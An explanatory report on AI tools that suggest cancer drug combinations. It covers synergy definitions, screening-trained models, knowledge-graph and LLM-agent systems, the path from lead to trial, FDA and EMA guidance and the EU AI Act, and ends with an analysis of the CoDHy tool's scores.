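# Safety and reliability of AI tools that suggest cancer drug combinations

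## How AI tools propose cancer drug combinations, and what can go wrong

Drug-combination hypothesis tools are software that suggests which drugs to test together against a given cancer, usually with a rank and a reason. Researchers in translational oncology, which aims to bring laboratory findings about cancer into use in patients, use these tools to choose a few experiments from a very large number of possible ones. A suggestion is called a lead until a laboratory tests it. It becomes a hit if it meets a success criterion that the laboratory set before the test. Some tools learn from past laboratory screens, others search databases of biological facts, and the newest use language models to read the literature and write proposals. A wrong suggestion can cause harm only if people act on it.

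### Why oncologists combine drugs, and why nobody can test every pair

Tumours are mixtures of cells, so a drug that kills most of them can leave a few resistant ones that grow back. A second drug with a different mechanism may kill the resistant cells before they multiply. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* gives this as the rationale for combinations in both cancer and infectious disease. Combinations can also help because patients differ. If some respond only to drug A and others only to drug B, giving everyone both drugs helps more people than giving everyone just one, even if neither drug makes the other more effective in any patient.

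Neither reason requires synergy, a combined effect larger than a stated reference model predicts from the two drugs alone. Yet many of these tools look for it. In *Additivity, Not Synergy, Underlies the Efficacy of Current Combination Regimens*, Schlachter, Miller and colleagues (2026) examined how much synergy had contributed to the results of five large, late-stage (phase III) trials in cancers of the bladder and urinary tract. For simulated patients, they added up the time that each drug alone had controlled the disease and compared the sum with the combination's result. None of the five combinations did significantly better than the sum, and two fell short of it. The same group had earlier analysed combinations that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1995 and 2020, and found that 95% did no better than addition predicts and 27% did significantly worse.

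Those were approved regimens, so the figures don't rule out a useful synergistic pair. But they do mean that even if a tool predicted synergy perfectly, oncologists still wouldn't know whether patients do better, which is what they care about.

The case for using software rests on the number of measurements needed to test every combination in the laboratory. One hundred drugs make 4,950 pairs (100 × 99 / 2). The effect of a pair depends on dose, so laboratories test each pair across a grid of doses. Ten doses of each drug require 100 measurements per pair, or 495,000 for all the pairs. That covers only one cell line, which is a set of cells from one tumour or tissue that laboratories grow indefinitely and use as a stand-in for it. Testing sixty cell lines would take 29.7 million measurements, without repeats.

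Laboratories can make far fewer measurements by limiting the doses, drug pairs or cell lines they test. For its ALMANAC database, the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) tested over 5,000 pairs from 104 drugs in 60 cell lines, but used only a few doses of each drug. *A review of deep learning approaches for drug synergy prediction in cancer* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the dose grids as three by three or five by three. *A pan-cancer screen identifies drug combination benefit in cancer cell lines* (Vis, Jaaks and colleagues, 2024) reports a screen of only 51 pairs but in 757 cell lines, which took 4.5 million measurements. At the same rate, testing all 4,950 pairs of 100 drugs would take about 437 million.

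Drug libraries can be much larger than a hundred drugs. Pourmousa, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *AI-driven discovery of synergistic drug combinations against pancreatic cancer*, started from 1,785 compounds, which make 1,592,220 possible pairs, and initially screened 496 of those pairs. Someone therefore has to choose which pairs to test. Vis and colleagues chose their 51 pairs from the literature and from what they knew of the drugs' mechanisms. A drug-combination hypothesis tool makes the same kind of selection from a far longer list.

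### Two rules for synergy that disagree

Suppose drug A kills 40% of the cells in a dish, drug B kills 30%, and the two together kill 55%. Whether this is synergy depends on how many cells we would expect the two drugs to kill if they didn't interact.

The highest single agent rule (HSA) compares the pair with the better drug alone. Drug A by itself killed 40%, so the HSA excess is 55 − 40 = +15 points. The Bliss rule assumes instead that the drugs act independently. Out of 100 cells drug A leaves 60 alive, drug B kills 30% of those 60, which is 18, and the expected total is 58 dead. In general, if the drugs alone kill fractions $a$ and $b$, Bliss expects

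$$a + b - ab = 0.40 + 0.30 - 0.12 = 0.58$$

and the Bliss excess is 55 − 58 = −3 points. So the same dish shows synergy under HSA and none under Bliss. A third rule, Loewe additivity, expects the effect that a drug would have if its partner were simply more of the same drug.

The choice of definition affects what a model learns, because developers have to label pairs "synergistic" or "non-synergistic" before they can train a model on them. Sukhachev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *CLC-Pred Synergy*, set the cut-off at an excess of 10. The pair above clears it under HSA and fails under Bliss, so two models trained on those two labels would learn opposite answers for the same pair. Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio (2015), in *What is synergy?*, recount that researchers at a 1992 conference in Saariselkä, Finland, agreed to write "Bliss synergy" or "Loewe synergy" to avoid this ambiguity.

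How rare synergy looks also depends on the cut-off. Vis and colleagues used a strict one, requiring a pair to leave at least 20% fewer cells alive than the Bliss model predicts or to be at least eight times as potent. About 12% of their 37,900 tests (each of one pair in one cell line) met it. In another 31%, the drugs did roughly what Bliss predicts, which can still kill many cells. The researchers therefore proposed measuring whether a beneficial combination cuts the number of living cells by at least half, whatever the type of benefit. This measure predicted responses in patients' tumours grown in mice better than synergy alone did.

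### Models trained on screening data

The most direct kind of tool learns from drug pairs measured in the laboratory and makes predictions for untested pairs. Its inputs describe the drugs, usually by chemical structure, and often the cell line too, for instance by which genes are active in it. In a simple example, *BiGSyn* (2026) describes training on every measured combination among 21 drugs and 29 cell lines, then ranking the unmeasured ones.

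CLC-Pred Synergy, a free web application, predicts whether two compounds are synergistic from their structures alone. To build it, Sukhachev and colleagues took the ALMANAC results for 99 drugs and described each pair by the small neighbourhoods of atoms in its two molecules. They then fitted a variant of naive Bayes, a statistical method that here weighs how typical those neighbourhoods are of synergistic and non-synergistic pairs. The application returns a table of predictions covering 45 cell lines. Each row gives a probability that the pair is synergistic and a separate probability that it is not, and the table is sorted by the difference. If both probabilities are low, the pair resembles nothing in the training data, and Sukhachev and colleagues advise against drawing any conclusion about its synergy.

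Pourmousa and colleagues screened all 496 pairs of the 32 most active compounds in their library against PANC-1, a pancreatic cancer cell line, and gave the results to three teams. Each team trained its own models and nominated 30 of 1.6 million candidate pairs. The laboratory then tested the 88 distinct nominations and found 51 synergistic, a hit rate of 58%.

Of the 496 training pairs, which no model had chosen, 256 (52%) were also synergistic. That rate is probably higher than a random draw from the full library would give, because the training pairs came from compounds already known to be active. Still, a model's hit rate means little unless it is compared with that of a simpler selection method.

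### Systems that reason over a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a database of entities such as genes and drugs, joined by labelled relations. For example, a relation can record that a drug targets a protein or that a protein is involved in a disease. A tool built on a knowledge graph can use the entities and relations around each drug to score a pair that no laboratory has tested together.

*DualKG-DC* (Gao, Perkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that uses a graph of 45,709 entities and 935,694 links. The system gives each entity an embedding, a list of 200 numbers, so that similar entities end up with similar embeddings. The numbers start out random. In each round, the system updates an entity's embedding from those of its neighbours, so after two rounds a drug's embedding carries information about its targets and whatever connects to those targets.

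To handle a drug pair, the program adds an artificial node, links it to both drugs, collects everything within two links, and computes an embedding for the new node in a similar way. It then combines this embedding with a disease's embedding to produce a score. Training adjusts the calculation until known treatments score high. Most tools start from a disease, but DualKG-DC users enter a drug pair and get back diseases it might treat.

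Such a score measures how closely a suggestion resembles treatments already on record. It doesn't estimate how many cells will die, and it can favour drugs just because they have many links in the graph. Wei, Day and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Meet Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Mechanistically Grounded Therapeutic Prioritization*, compared the top 30 single drugs from two systems for each of five cancers. TxGNN, which works from a graph alone, suggested old chemotherapies such as lomustine and carmustine more often than the other system did. These drugs have many links in the graph because doctors have used them across many cancers.

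Graph data may also lack the information needed to predict synergy. In one version of the graph behind *SynDRep*, embedding models predicted relations between drugs at close to chance. Performance became respectable only after the developers fed the embeddings to a second model trained on synergy data. Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical knowledge graphs driving new target identification and novel drug discovery*, reasonably conclude that these graphs gather and prioritise evidence but do not automatically prove anything.

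### LLM agents that search, propose and rank

A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. It does this by estimating which word or word fragment comes next (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs4All*). An agent is a program that runs an LLM in a loop and lets it use other software. For example, the LLM can run a literature search and use the results to generate the next step. The user asks a question in ordinary language, such as which drugs to combine against a certain leukaemia. The output is usually a ranked list of written hypotheses, each with a rationale.

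The ranking often comes from a tournament. *HypoEvolve* (2026) prints the prompt for one, in which an LLM receives two hypotheses about new uses for drugs in the same cancer and must pick the stronger or declare a tie. The criteria are whether the drug would plausibly work better in this cancer than in others, whether its target has a known role in the disease, and whether the hypothesis makes a concrete prediction. The LLM also gives up to three sentences of reasoning and rates its confidence as high, medium or low. None of the criteria is a measured effect on cells, so a hypothesis could in principle rank first because it is well argued.

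Small choices in the set-up change the output a lot. Wei and colleagues asked the LLM GPT-4 for drugs in a single prompt and recovered 14% of the treatments in a physician-curated catalogue. When they had the model first break the disease down into its mechanisms and then name drugs against those, recall rose to 60%. Their full system, DrugKLM, adds knowledge-graph embeddings and reached 81%. It then has an LLM weigh the evidence for each drug and disease and assign a confidence from 0 to 100 under a fixed guideline. (DrugKLM ranks single drugs, but nothing stops a developer from doing the same with pairs.)

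These kinds of tool overlap, as DrugKLM suggests. The tool in *Mechanistically Explainable AI Model for Predicting Synergistic Cancer Therapy Combinations* combines a knowledge graph with an LLM that is given trial data, summaries of publications and a database of screening results. A buyer of a product like this has to ask about each part separately, because the screening data, the graph and the LLM can be wrong in different ways.

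### From a suggestion to a trial

*Reviewing the Computational Landscape of Drug Repurposing* divides finding new uses for drugs into hypothesis generation, preclinical evaluation and clinical validation, and places AI mainly in the first stage. If a tool ranks drugs A and B first for pancreatic cancer, the combination still needs preclinical evaluation and clinical validation.

The research team decides whether to test the pair in the laboratory, even when the tool is one of the more autonomous agents. *Eye on AI*, a series from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), describes two such agents, Co-Scientist and Robin, and in both cases human experts selected which proposals to test. If the team goes ahead, it treats one or more cell lines with a grid of doses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) reports tests of this kind on seven proposed combinations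 in two leukaemia cell lines. After the tests, the head of the laboratory judges whether the result counts as a hit.

Cell lines are cheap and fast to test, but they are crude models of tumors, and occasionally one represents a different cancer than researchers think. Sukhachev and colleagues note that researchers long treated the line MDA-MB-435 as breast cancer until others found that it behaves like melanoma. It is still in the panel of 60 cell lines that the NCI screened.

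A hit is then tested in models closer to a patient. Laboratories can grow fresh tumour tissue in a dish, or implant it in mice to make a patient-derived xenograft. The team and its funders decide whether to pay for these tests, and an animal-ethics committee has to approve the protocol for animal work. *Functional Drug Screening in the Era of Precision Medicine* describes one study in which only 33% of attempts to establish a xenograft succeeded, but 11 of 12 xenografts given the patient's own drug responded as the patient had. In another study, implanted tumours took 89 days on average to establish, and one of the two patients treated according to the mouse results did not respond to a therapy that had worked in the matching mouse. Further animal studies show how the drug pair affects the whole body and what dose it can tolerate.

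More people then decide whether a trial goes ahead. A sponsor, often a company or a public institute, decides whether to fund it. A regulator such as the FDA may have to allow it, an ethics board reviews it, and each patient decides whether to take part. NCI-MATCH, a large trial that matched drugs to mutations, had approval from a central review board and written consent from every patient, according to *Molecular Landscape and Actionable Alterations in a Genomically Guided Cancer Clinical Trial*. A high rank from an AI tool would not meet the evidence standards of NCI-MATCH or its successor for drug pairs, ComboMATCH. NCI-MATCH accepted only treatments with an established dose for phase II trials (mid-sized tests of whether a treatment works) and at least provisional evidence of activity in patients. ComboMATCH looks for combinations with compelling evidence from animal studies, according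 to *Precision Oncology*.

Even a drug pair that reaches a clinical trial may not become a treatment. Crizotinib plus sunitinib showed efficacy in 14 xenografts, especially those with low activity of the gene PTPN12, and entered a clinical trial. According to *In Vivo Modeling of Human Breast Cancer*, the researchers then moved on to sitravatinib, a single drug that hits the same range of targets.

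*Artificial intelligence and anti-cancer drugs* (Nagrami, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) finds that many AI studies of new uses for existing cancer drugs report a computer ranking or a result in cells, and that very few progress to animal efficacy studies or prospective trials. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (McKenna, 2026) reports that developing a cancer drug generally takes about 14 years and costs about 1.2 billion US dollars, with a 4.1% success rate in clinical trials.

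### What can go wrong

The most common failure is probably a false lead that wastes work. The models in CLC-Pred Synergy, for example, have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.687, meaning that they flag 68.7% of the synergistic pairs and correctly reject 68.7% of the rest. On average, only 114 of roughly 4,850 pairs per model were synergistic. A laboratory that tested every flagged pair in such a set would find about 78 synergistic pairs and about 1,480 false positives. Testing the highest-ranked pairs first should do better, and this is how the developers intend people to use the tool.

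The same figures imply that the model rejects about 36 synergistic pairs. These errors are harder to notice than false leads, which fail in laboratory tests within weeks, because nobody tests the pairs at the bottom of the list and every later check applies only to pairs that somebody put forward.

Taking a toxic pair forward is more serious. A synergy score from cancer cell lines contains no information about healthy tissue. Two drugs that together kill any dividing cell could score very well but also kill bone marrow cells. Some software does check for toxicity (Li and colleagues list SynToxProfiler, which evaluates it alongside synergy and efficacy), but a user can't assume that a given tool does.

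Drugs can also make each other less effective without being toxic. Schlachter and colleagues found that the chemotherapy drug carboplatin blunted the benefit of immunotherapy, while the closely related drug cisplatin did not. They think this helps explain the failure of two phase III trials that allowed either drug and enrolled 2,223 patients in total. Both trials predate the current tools, but they show that a poor combination may not be discovered until it reaches large, late-stage trials.

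A drug combination suggested by a research tool reaches a patient only if people order the compounds, call the result a hit, approve the animal work, fund the trial and sign the consent form. Any of them can stop it, which is the main reason to regard a research tool as less dangerous than software that recommends treatment directly. But this protection depends on the quality of the evidence each person looks at. If the laboratory head, the funder and the ethics board all rely on the same machine-written rationale, their three approvals protect patients no more than one would.

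Some suggested combinations could also reach patients on one doctor's judgement, without animal studies, ethics board review or a trial. Many of the drugs in these lists are already on the market, and in many countries a doctor may prescribe an approved drug for a use that the regulator never assessed. A patient with few options left could read a preprint or press release about a pair that looked promising in a single cell line, and ask for it. This concern is based on how prescribing works, not on a recorded case.

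## Defining what the tool may be used for

A context of use is a statement of the question a tool helps to answer and the part its output plays in the decision. A team should write one before testing the tool, because the accuracy it needs depends on how people will use its output.

CLC-Pred Synergy is a good example, because only about 5% of the pairs it flags are synergistic. If a laboratory has room on a plate for four extra pairs and picks four flagged ones at random, the chance that at least one is synergistic is about 19%, compared with 9% for four pairs picked without the tool. That is a reasonable use of wells that would otherwise stay empty. But a laboratory that picks one flagged pair and goes straight to a mouse study will choose a pair without synergy about 19 times out of 20.

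### Writing the statement

In FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about drugs, the context of use is the "specific role and scope" of the model. The role is what people do with the output. The scope is whether the output settles the question alone or alongside other evidence, such as animal or clinical studies. A laboratory with spare wells could write:

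> We use version 2.3 of the tool to choose four drug pairs for the 64 spare wells on our next screening plate. The tool ranks pairs of approved drugs by predicted Bliss excess in PANC-1 cells. We take the four highest-ranked pairs that we can buy, without considering other evidence. We judge whether a pair is a hit using only our own measurements. Nobody may use the ranking to choose a pair for animals or patients, or to drop a pair from another project.

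The version number matters because developers retrain their models, and test results for one version may not hold for the next. Naming the cell line and the synergy rule makes it harder to mistake a PANC-1 score for a prediction about pancreatic cancer in general. FDA doesn't ask for a list of forbidden uses like the one in the last sentence, but it's easy to add, and a colleague who finds the spreadsheet a year later can see from it that the team checked the ranking only for spare wells.

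A statement such as "supports drug discovery in oncology" is too vague to establish how much testing the tool needs, because it could mean choosing combinations to try in spare wells on a plate or in a mouse study.

### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA's method for deciding how much checking a model needs for a given context of use has seven steps. The team defines the question (step 1) and the context of use (step 2), then rates the model risk (step 3). It plans how to show that the output is credible for that use (step 4), carries out the plan (step 5), reports the results and any departures from the plan (step 6), and decides whether the model is good enough (step 7).

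The question in step 1 has to be narrow and tied to a specific decision, such as "Which one pair should we test in mice this year?" A question like "Which combinations work in pancreatic cancer?" is too broad because it isn't tied to any decision.

Model risk, in step 3, combines two ratings. Model influence is the weight of the AI's evidence relative to all the other evidence on the question. Decision consequence is the severity and probability of a bad outcome if the decision is wrong. The consequence doesn't depend on the AI's role in the decision, so FDA wants the two rated independently. A team can, however, lower the model influence by bringing in other evidence.

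FDA works through two hypothetical cases. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and every participant in earlier trials stayed in hospital under observation for 24 hours after the dose. The sponsor now wants to send low-risk participants home, using only an AI model to identify them. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high. Drug B comes in vials, and an AI system analyses images of them to check the volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, so the influence is low and the model risk is medium.

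Model risk in this sense depends on how the software is used. If the manufacturer of Drug B stopped measuring samples, the system would become high-risk even if its code stayed the same.

FDA adapted these ideas from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices. It gives no formula or numerical thresholds, so the ratings depend on judgement, often that of people who would like to use the tool. To address this, FDA advises sponsors to discuss the ratings with the agency early on. A laboratory doing exploratory research is unlikely to do that, but it can at least ask someone outside the project to do the rating.

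The rating determines how much the plan in step 4 must contain. FDA may ask for minimal information about some low-risk models, but for high-risk ones it may ask for everything on a long list, including the model's inputs, outputs and structure, the source of the training data and how the developers labelled it. The list also includes performance, with confidence intervals, on test data independent of the training data. If a person works with the model, the evaluation should measure how well the two perform together.

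A model that falls short in step 7 may still be usable. The sponsor can add other kinds of evidence, test more rigorously or add training data, introduce controls to limit harm, or change the modelling approach. Failing that, the sponsor can revise or reject the context of use. For a combination tool, adding evidence is usually the most practical option. If a laboratory tests the ten top-ranked pairs in cells and takes the best one into mice, the tool only supplies a shortlist, so its mistakes matter less.

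### Where the draft stands in December 2026

FDA excludes drug discovery from the draft, in both the main text and a footnote, but doesn't define where discovery ends. A laboratory choosing drug pairs to screen therefore has no reason to expect FDA to ask for anything in the draft. Even within its scope, the draft isn't binding, and every page is marked "Not for Implementation".

FDA has not finalised the draft guidance. FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists the drug guidances that the agency issued between 12 January and 20 October 2026, and does not include a final version. In June, FDA official Anindita Saha told a conference that the agency was working to finalise the draft and going through more than 1,400 comments, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *DIA*.

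A second draft doesn't seem to be on the way either. FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026), the drug centre's February list of new and revised drafts for the year, doesn't include one. The July update adds one document on AI, about software assurance in manufacturing and clinical investigations (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*). The timing is hard to predict because the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer have all left. The acting commissioner still calls AI a top priority (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*).

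Under an executive order, federal agencies now write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (FDA, 2026), so any final version of the guidance may have a different title.

### Ten principles from FDA and EMA

In January 2026 FDA and its European counterpart, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), agreed on ten principles for using AI in drug development. Each takes up only a sentence or two in EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). In shortened form:

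1. Human-centric design: developers and users respect ethical and human-centric values.
2. Risk-based approach: the amount of validation and oversight matches the context of use and the model risk.
3. Standards: the technology meets legal, ethical, technical, scientific, cybersecurity and regulatory standards.
4. Context of use: the technology has a well-defined role and scope.
5. Expertise: the team includes people who know the AI and people who know the setting in which it works.
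6. Documentation: the team records data sources, processing steps and analytical decisions so that others can trace and verify them.
7. Model design: developers follow good software practice and use suitable data, with attention to interpretability and predictive performance.
8. Performance assessment: tests cover the complete system, including the interaction between people and AI.
9. Life cycle management: the team monitors the technology on a schedule and re-evaluates it periodically.
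10. Clear information: users and patients get a plain-language account of the context of use, performance, limitations and updates.

The agencies say the principles apply to four phases of a drug's life: nonclinical, clinical, post-marketing and manufacturing. GovCIO Media's *FDA Outlines AI Principles for Drug Development* describes them as starting from "early research", but the agencies don't list discovery as a phase. They don't expressly exclude it either, whereas FDA's draft does.

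Five of the ten principles mention the context of use, so a team that hasn't defined one can't really follow the others. It can't match validation to an undefined use or tell users the tool's limitations.

The documentation principle covers "analytical decisions" as well as data. For a drug combination, that means recording the database release, the model version, the synergy rule, and who removed which pairs from the ranking and why. If an LLM agent searches the literature, the team has to save these records when it runs the search, because the same question may produce a different list next month, after new papers have appeared or the provider has changed the model.

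Principle 8 can change the result of an evaluation considerably. Suppose a tool proposes ten pairs and five of them would succeed in the laboratory, a success rate of 50%. If a pharmacologist removes four of the bad pairs and one good one, four of the remaining five are good, so the tool and the pharmacologist together reach 80%. A pharmacologist who finds every machine-written rationale convincing removes nothing, and the rate stays at 50%. One who rejects pairs because the drugs are unfamiliar could lower it. The team can check which of these is happening by giving reviewers a set of pairs with known but hidden results and counting how many good and bad ones they keep.

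### What European rules say about research tools

EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) covers drug discovery. According to the paper, AI in discovery can have low regulatory impact if poor performance affects only the developer. But if the results become part of the evidence for a regulator, the developer should follow the principles for non-clinical development. These include extending standard operating procedures to the AI and, where it applies, following good laboratory practice, the international quality rules for safety studies. Models that affect patient safety, for instance by informing the design of a first trial in humans, may also need prospective tests and analyses that the developer specified beforehand.

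EMA also asks sponsors to check discovery models and data for bias against people with less common genotypes. Synergy models are vulnerable to this bias because a panel of 60 cell lines represents at most 60 people.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, exempts some research tools completely. Article 2(6), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output. Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development work on an AI system before it reaches the market or enters service.

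The important words are "sole purpose". A model that a university group trained on screening data, purely to choose laboratory experiments, fits them well. A commercial LLM inside a literature-searching agent does not, because its developer built it for all kinds of work. The Act's recitals explain the intention behind its articles, and AI Act Explorer's *Recital 25* confirms that the exclusion covers systems specifically developed for research and that any other AI system researchers use remains subject to the Act. The LLM is therefore not exempt when used for research, though most of the duties fall on the company that provides it.

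It is less clear whether the exemption covers a product sold only to research laboratories. Stakeholders have asked for guidance on how the exemptions apply to pre-clinical research and product development, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union). Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* shows that the European Commission's original proposal did not change the wording of Article 2(6), but a developer who relies on the exemption should check the final text.

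### One tool, four uses

A hypothetical tool uses laboratory screens and published papers to rank pairs of approved drugs against pancreatic cancer. The table rates four uses of that ranking according to FDA's definitions, although FDA would not assess the uses that fall within discovery.

| Use | Model influence | Decision consequence | Minimum evidence | Likely rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Fill spare wells in a screen | High: the ranking alone picks the pairs | Low: wasted wells | The tool beats random choice on past screens | Outside the FDA draft; the EU research exemption may apply |
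| (b) Pick the only pair for a mouse study | High if the rank alone decides; medium if cell tests also count | Medium: animals, money and months of work | Hits in several cell lines; a check of the tool's sources; known toxicities of both drugs | Animal-ethics approval; good laboratory practice for safety studies that will support an application |
| (c) Support a trial application | Low if other studies make the case; high if the prediction replaces one | High: patients take the drugs | The studies themselves, plus a credibility report if the prediction counts as evidence | FDA draft; EMA principles for non-clinical work |
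| (d) Advise on one patient | High: there may be no other evidence on the pair | High: severe toxicity or loss of a better treatment | Clinical evidence for the pair; tests of doctors using the tool | Possibly medical-device law; the EU research exemption no longer fits |

For the spare wells, high influence is acceptable because little depends on the choice. Neither of FDA's worked cases combines high influence with such minor consequences. A strict reader of its risk matrix might call this use medium risk, but low seems more sensible because the worst outcome is four uninformative results. Comparing the tool's choices with random ones is enough, and the laboratory can do that in an afternoon if it has an old screen that the developers didn't use for training.

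Using the tool to choose a drug pair for a mouse study requires stronger evidence that the tool is reliable, mainly because choosing one pair means giving up the others, and the group may have no money left to try another if it fails. The cheapest improvement is to test a shortlist in cells first, so that the choice depends less on the tool. The group should also decide before the study begins whether the mouse data might later support a trial, because it can't apply good laboratory practice retroactively.

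In a trial application, it matters how the applicant cites the tool. "We first considered this pair because a model ranked it highly" is history, and the case for the trial then rests on the cell, animal and human data. "The model predicts that the pair will be effective at half the usual dose" is evidence about safety and effectiveness. It falls within FDA's draft, because the agency counts applications to begin human trials as regulatory decision-making. If the other data are strong, the prediction has low influence and the model risk is medium, as with the vials of Drug B. If the prediction stands in for a missing toxicity study, the risk is high and the sponsor should talk to FDA before submitting anything. (FDA has separate expectations for trials of combinations, whether or not AI suggested them.)

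The ranking can't support advice about one patient, because predictions about cancer cells don't cover toxicity. The developer should forbid such advice in the context of use unless clinical evidence supports the drug pair, in which case the doctor can rely on that evidence instead.

The law also depends on what the tool is used for. EMA notes that software for managing an individual patient may count as a medical device, which other bodies regulate. FDA makes a similar point about AI models in a footnote to its draft. In January 2026, FDA loosened its policy on clinical decision support, which is software that advises doctors. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* describes the change as less oversight for tools whose analysis a clinician can independently review. That condition would be hard to meet for a ranking computed from thousands of learned numbers. The new policy also covers some software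 that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate, but the National Law Review points out that FDA hasn't explained how it will decide when that is the case. In August 2026, FDA was still asking for comments on how to regulate generative AI tools as devices.

### How strict the rules for discovery should be

There is a good case for light rules. A false lead in a screen wastes a few wells, and later checks can normally stop it before it reaches a patient. Most leads fail with or without AI. Heavy paperwork would also be much harder on university groups that give their tools away than on large companies. If validating a tool cost more than the experiments it was choosing between, laboratories would go back to picking drug pairs by hunch, without any validation.

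But those checks miss the good pairs that the tool ranked too low, and they protect patients only if the lead goes through them. A lead can also move from one use to the next without anyone deciding that it should.

A series of small, fairly reasonable choices can extend a tool's use beyond what it was tested for. Suppose the tool has been tested only on whether it beats random choice for spare wells. In March the laboratory tests its four spare-well pairs, and one kills far more PANC-1 cells than expected. In May the group describes that pair in a grant application as "prioritised by AI". In the autumn it has money for one mouse study and picks the pair that is already in the grant. A year later the trial application cites the tool's score next to the mouse data. Meanwhile, an oncologist whose patient has run out of options reads the university's press release and opens the tool's website.

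It is unclear how often a tool's use drifts toward higher-stakes questions, but current rules would do little to prevent it. Applying FDA's seven steps would expose the drift, because each new use raises a new question with greater consequences. But the drift begins in discovery, which FDA's draft guidance leaves out. EMA's rule applies to discovery only if the result later becomes evidence for a regulator, and researchers don't know whether it will when they run the experiment. By the time they find out, the developer may have updated the model, and the original ranking may be impossible to reproduce. Henderson notes in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* that many discovery tools were never validated to the standard an outside reviewer would expect. He advises teams to write a context of use early and not to assume that discovery will stay out of scope.

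The best compromise is probably light testing requirements in discovery and strict record-keeping. Saving the model version, inputs and ranking takes minutes at the time but may be impossible a year later. The group should store the context of use in the same file as the score, so that anyone who copies the file gets both. Before the group commits animals or money to a lead, someone should write and sign a new context-of-use statement for the new question. The developer can help by printing the permitted use at the top of the results page, where an oncologist who found the tool through a press release will see it.

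## Working out what the tool's scores measure

A context of use has to state the quantity by which the tool ranks drug pairs. In the spare-wells example, this was predicted Bliss excess in PANC-1 cells, which a laboratory can compare with its own measurements. Many tools instead give each lead a score out of ten that combines several quantities, and it can be hard to find out what a score of 9 means.

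CoDHy is a good tool to examine because its developers published the design, an evaluation and complete examples of the output. Younis, Basak and colleagues (2026) present it in *From Literature to Hypotheses* as an "AI Co-Scientist" for cancer drug combinations. It is a different system from Co-Scientist, the agent whose proposals a laboratory tested in leukaemia cells. The user enters a cancer type and a biomarker, which here is a gene such as EGFR whose state may affect which drugs work. In the published examples, CoDHy returns four ranked drug pairs.

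### From a gene and a cancer to four ranked pairs

CoDHy starts by collecting facts about the gene and the cancer from twelve public databases and from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical papers. The databases record, among other things, which drugs act on which proteins, which genes cancer cells need to survive, and which side effects each drug has. CoDHy joins these facts into a small knowledge graph for that one question.

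Node2Vec then gives each entity in the graph an embedding. It takes many random walks through the graph, repeatedly stepping from an entity to one of its neighbours, and adjusts the embeddings until entities that often appear close together on these walks have similar embeddings. Two drugs that act on the same protein will usually have similar embeddings even if no link joins them. CoDHy can therefore propose pairs that the graph doesn't directly support. It labels these pairs "inferred similarity" and the others "direct graph evidence".

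The standard version of Node2Vec ignores the labels on the links, so a walk follows "inhibits this protein" and "causes this side effect" links in the same way. Closeness alone also isn't a reason to combine two drugs, because if they are close because they do the same thing, the second may add little.

An LLM agent uses the graph and the embeddings to write the hypotheses, each with a pair, a mechanism and a rationale. A second agent checks each hypothesis and gives a verdict, such as "proceed", "caution" or "reject". Finally, CoDHy computes a composite score from the graph evidence and a safety score that an LLM assigns.

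### The score on eight published leads

Younis and colleagues print the full output for two genes in invasive breast cancer:

| Gene | Pair | Score | Safety | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGFR | Afatinib + palbociclib | 9.0 | 8 | Proceed | Direct graph evidence |
| EGFR | Lapatinib + AZD9291 | 9.0 | 8 | Caution | Inferred similarity |
| EGFR | Osimertinib + fulvestrant | 9.0 | 8 | Proceed | Inferred similarity |
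| EGFR | Ceritinib + everolimus | 9.0 | 8 | Proceed | Direct graph evidence |
| PIK3CA | Palbociclib + everolimus | 5.0 | 8 | Reject | Direct graph evidence |
| PIK3CA | Alpelisib + temozolomide | 4.91 | 8 | Proceed (with caution) | Inferred similarity |
| PIK3CA | AZD8186 + everolimus | 4.8 | 8 | Proceed (with caution) | Direct graph evidence |
| PIK3CA | BKM120 + trametinib | 4.8 | 8 | Reject | Inferred similarity |

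All eight pairs have a safety score of 8, so safety has no effect on their order. If the two parts of the composite count equally, the graph evidence score must be 10 for every EGFR pair (because (10 + 8) / 2 = 9) and between 1.6 and 2.0 for the PIK3CA pairs. The EGFR pairs have probably all reached the top of the graph evidence scale. Their composite scores are tied, so the score doesn't explain why afatinib plus palbociclib ranks first.

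A constant safety score is a common symptom of asking an LLM for a rating. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that such ratings bunch near the top of the scale and often tie. They are also unstable. When the researchers asked for the same rating ten times, at least one answer in five differed from the most frequent one. So an 8 for every pair is weak evidence that the pairs are equally safe, and it would still be weak evidence if one of them had received a 7. (Assessing toxicity properly takes quite different data.)

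More seriously, CoDHy's own second agent rejected the top pair on the PIK3CA list, palbociclib plus everolimus. The rejection evidently doesn't lower the score enough to move the pair out of first place, if it affects the score at all. A script that takes the top pair for each of 200 genes would therefore include this one, although a scientist who read the whole entry would notice the word "reject".

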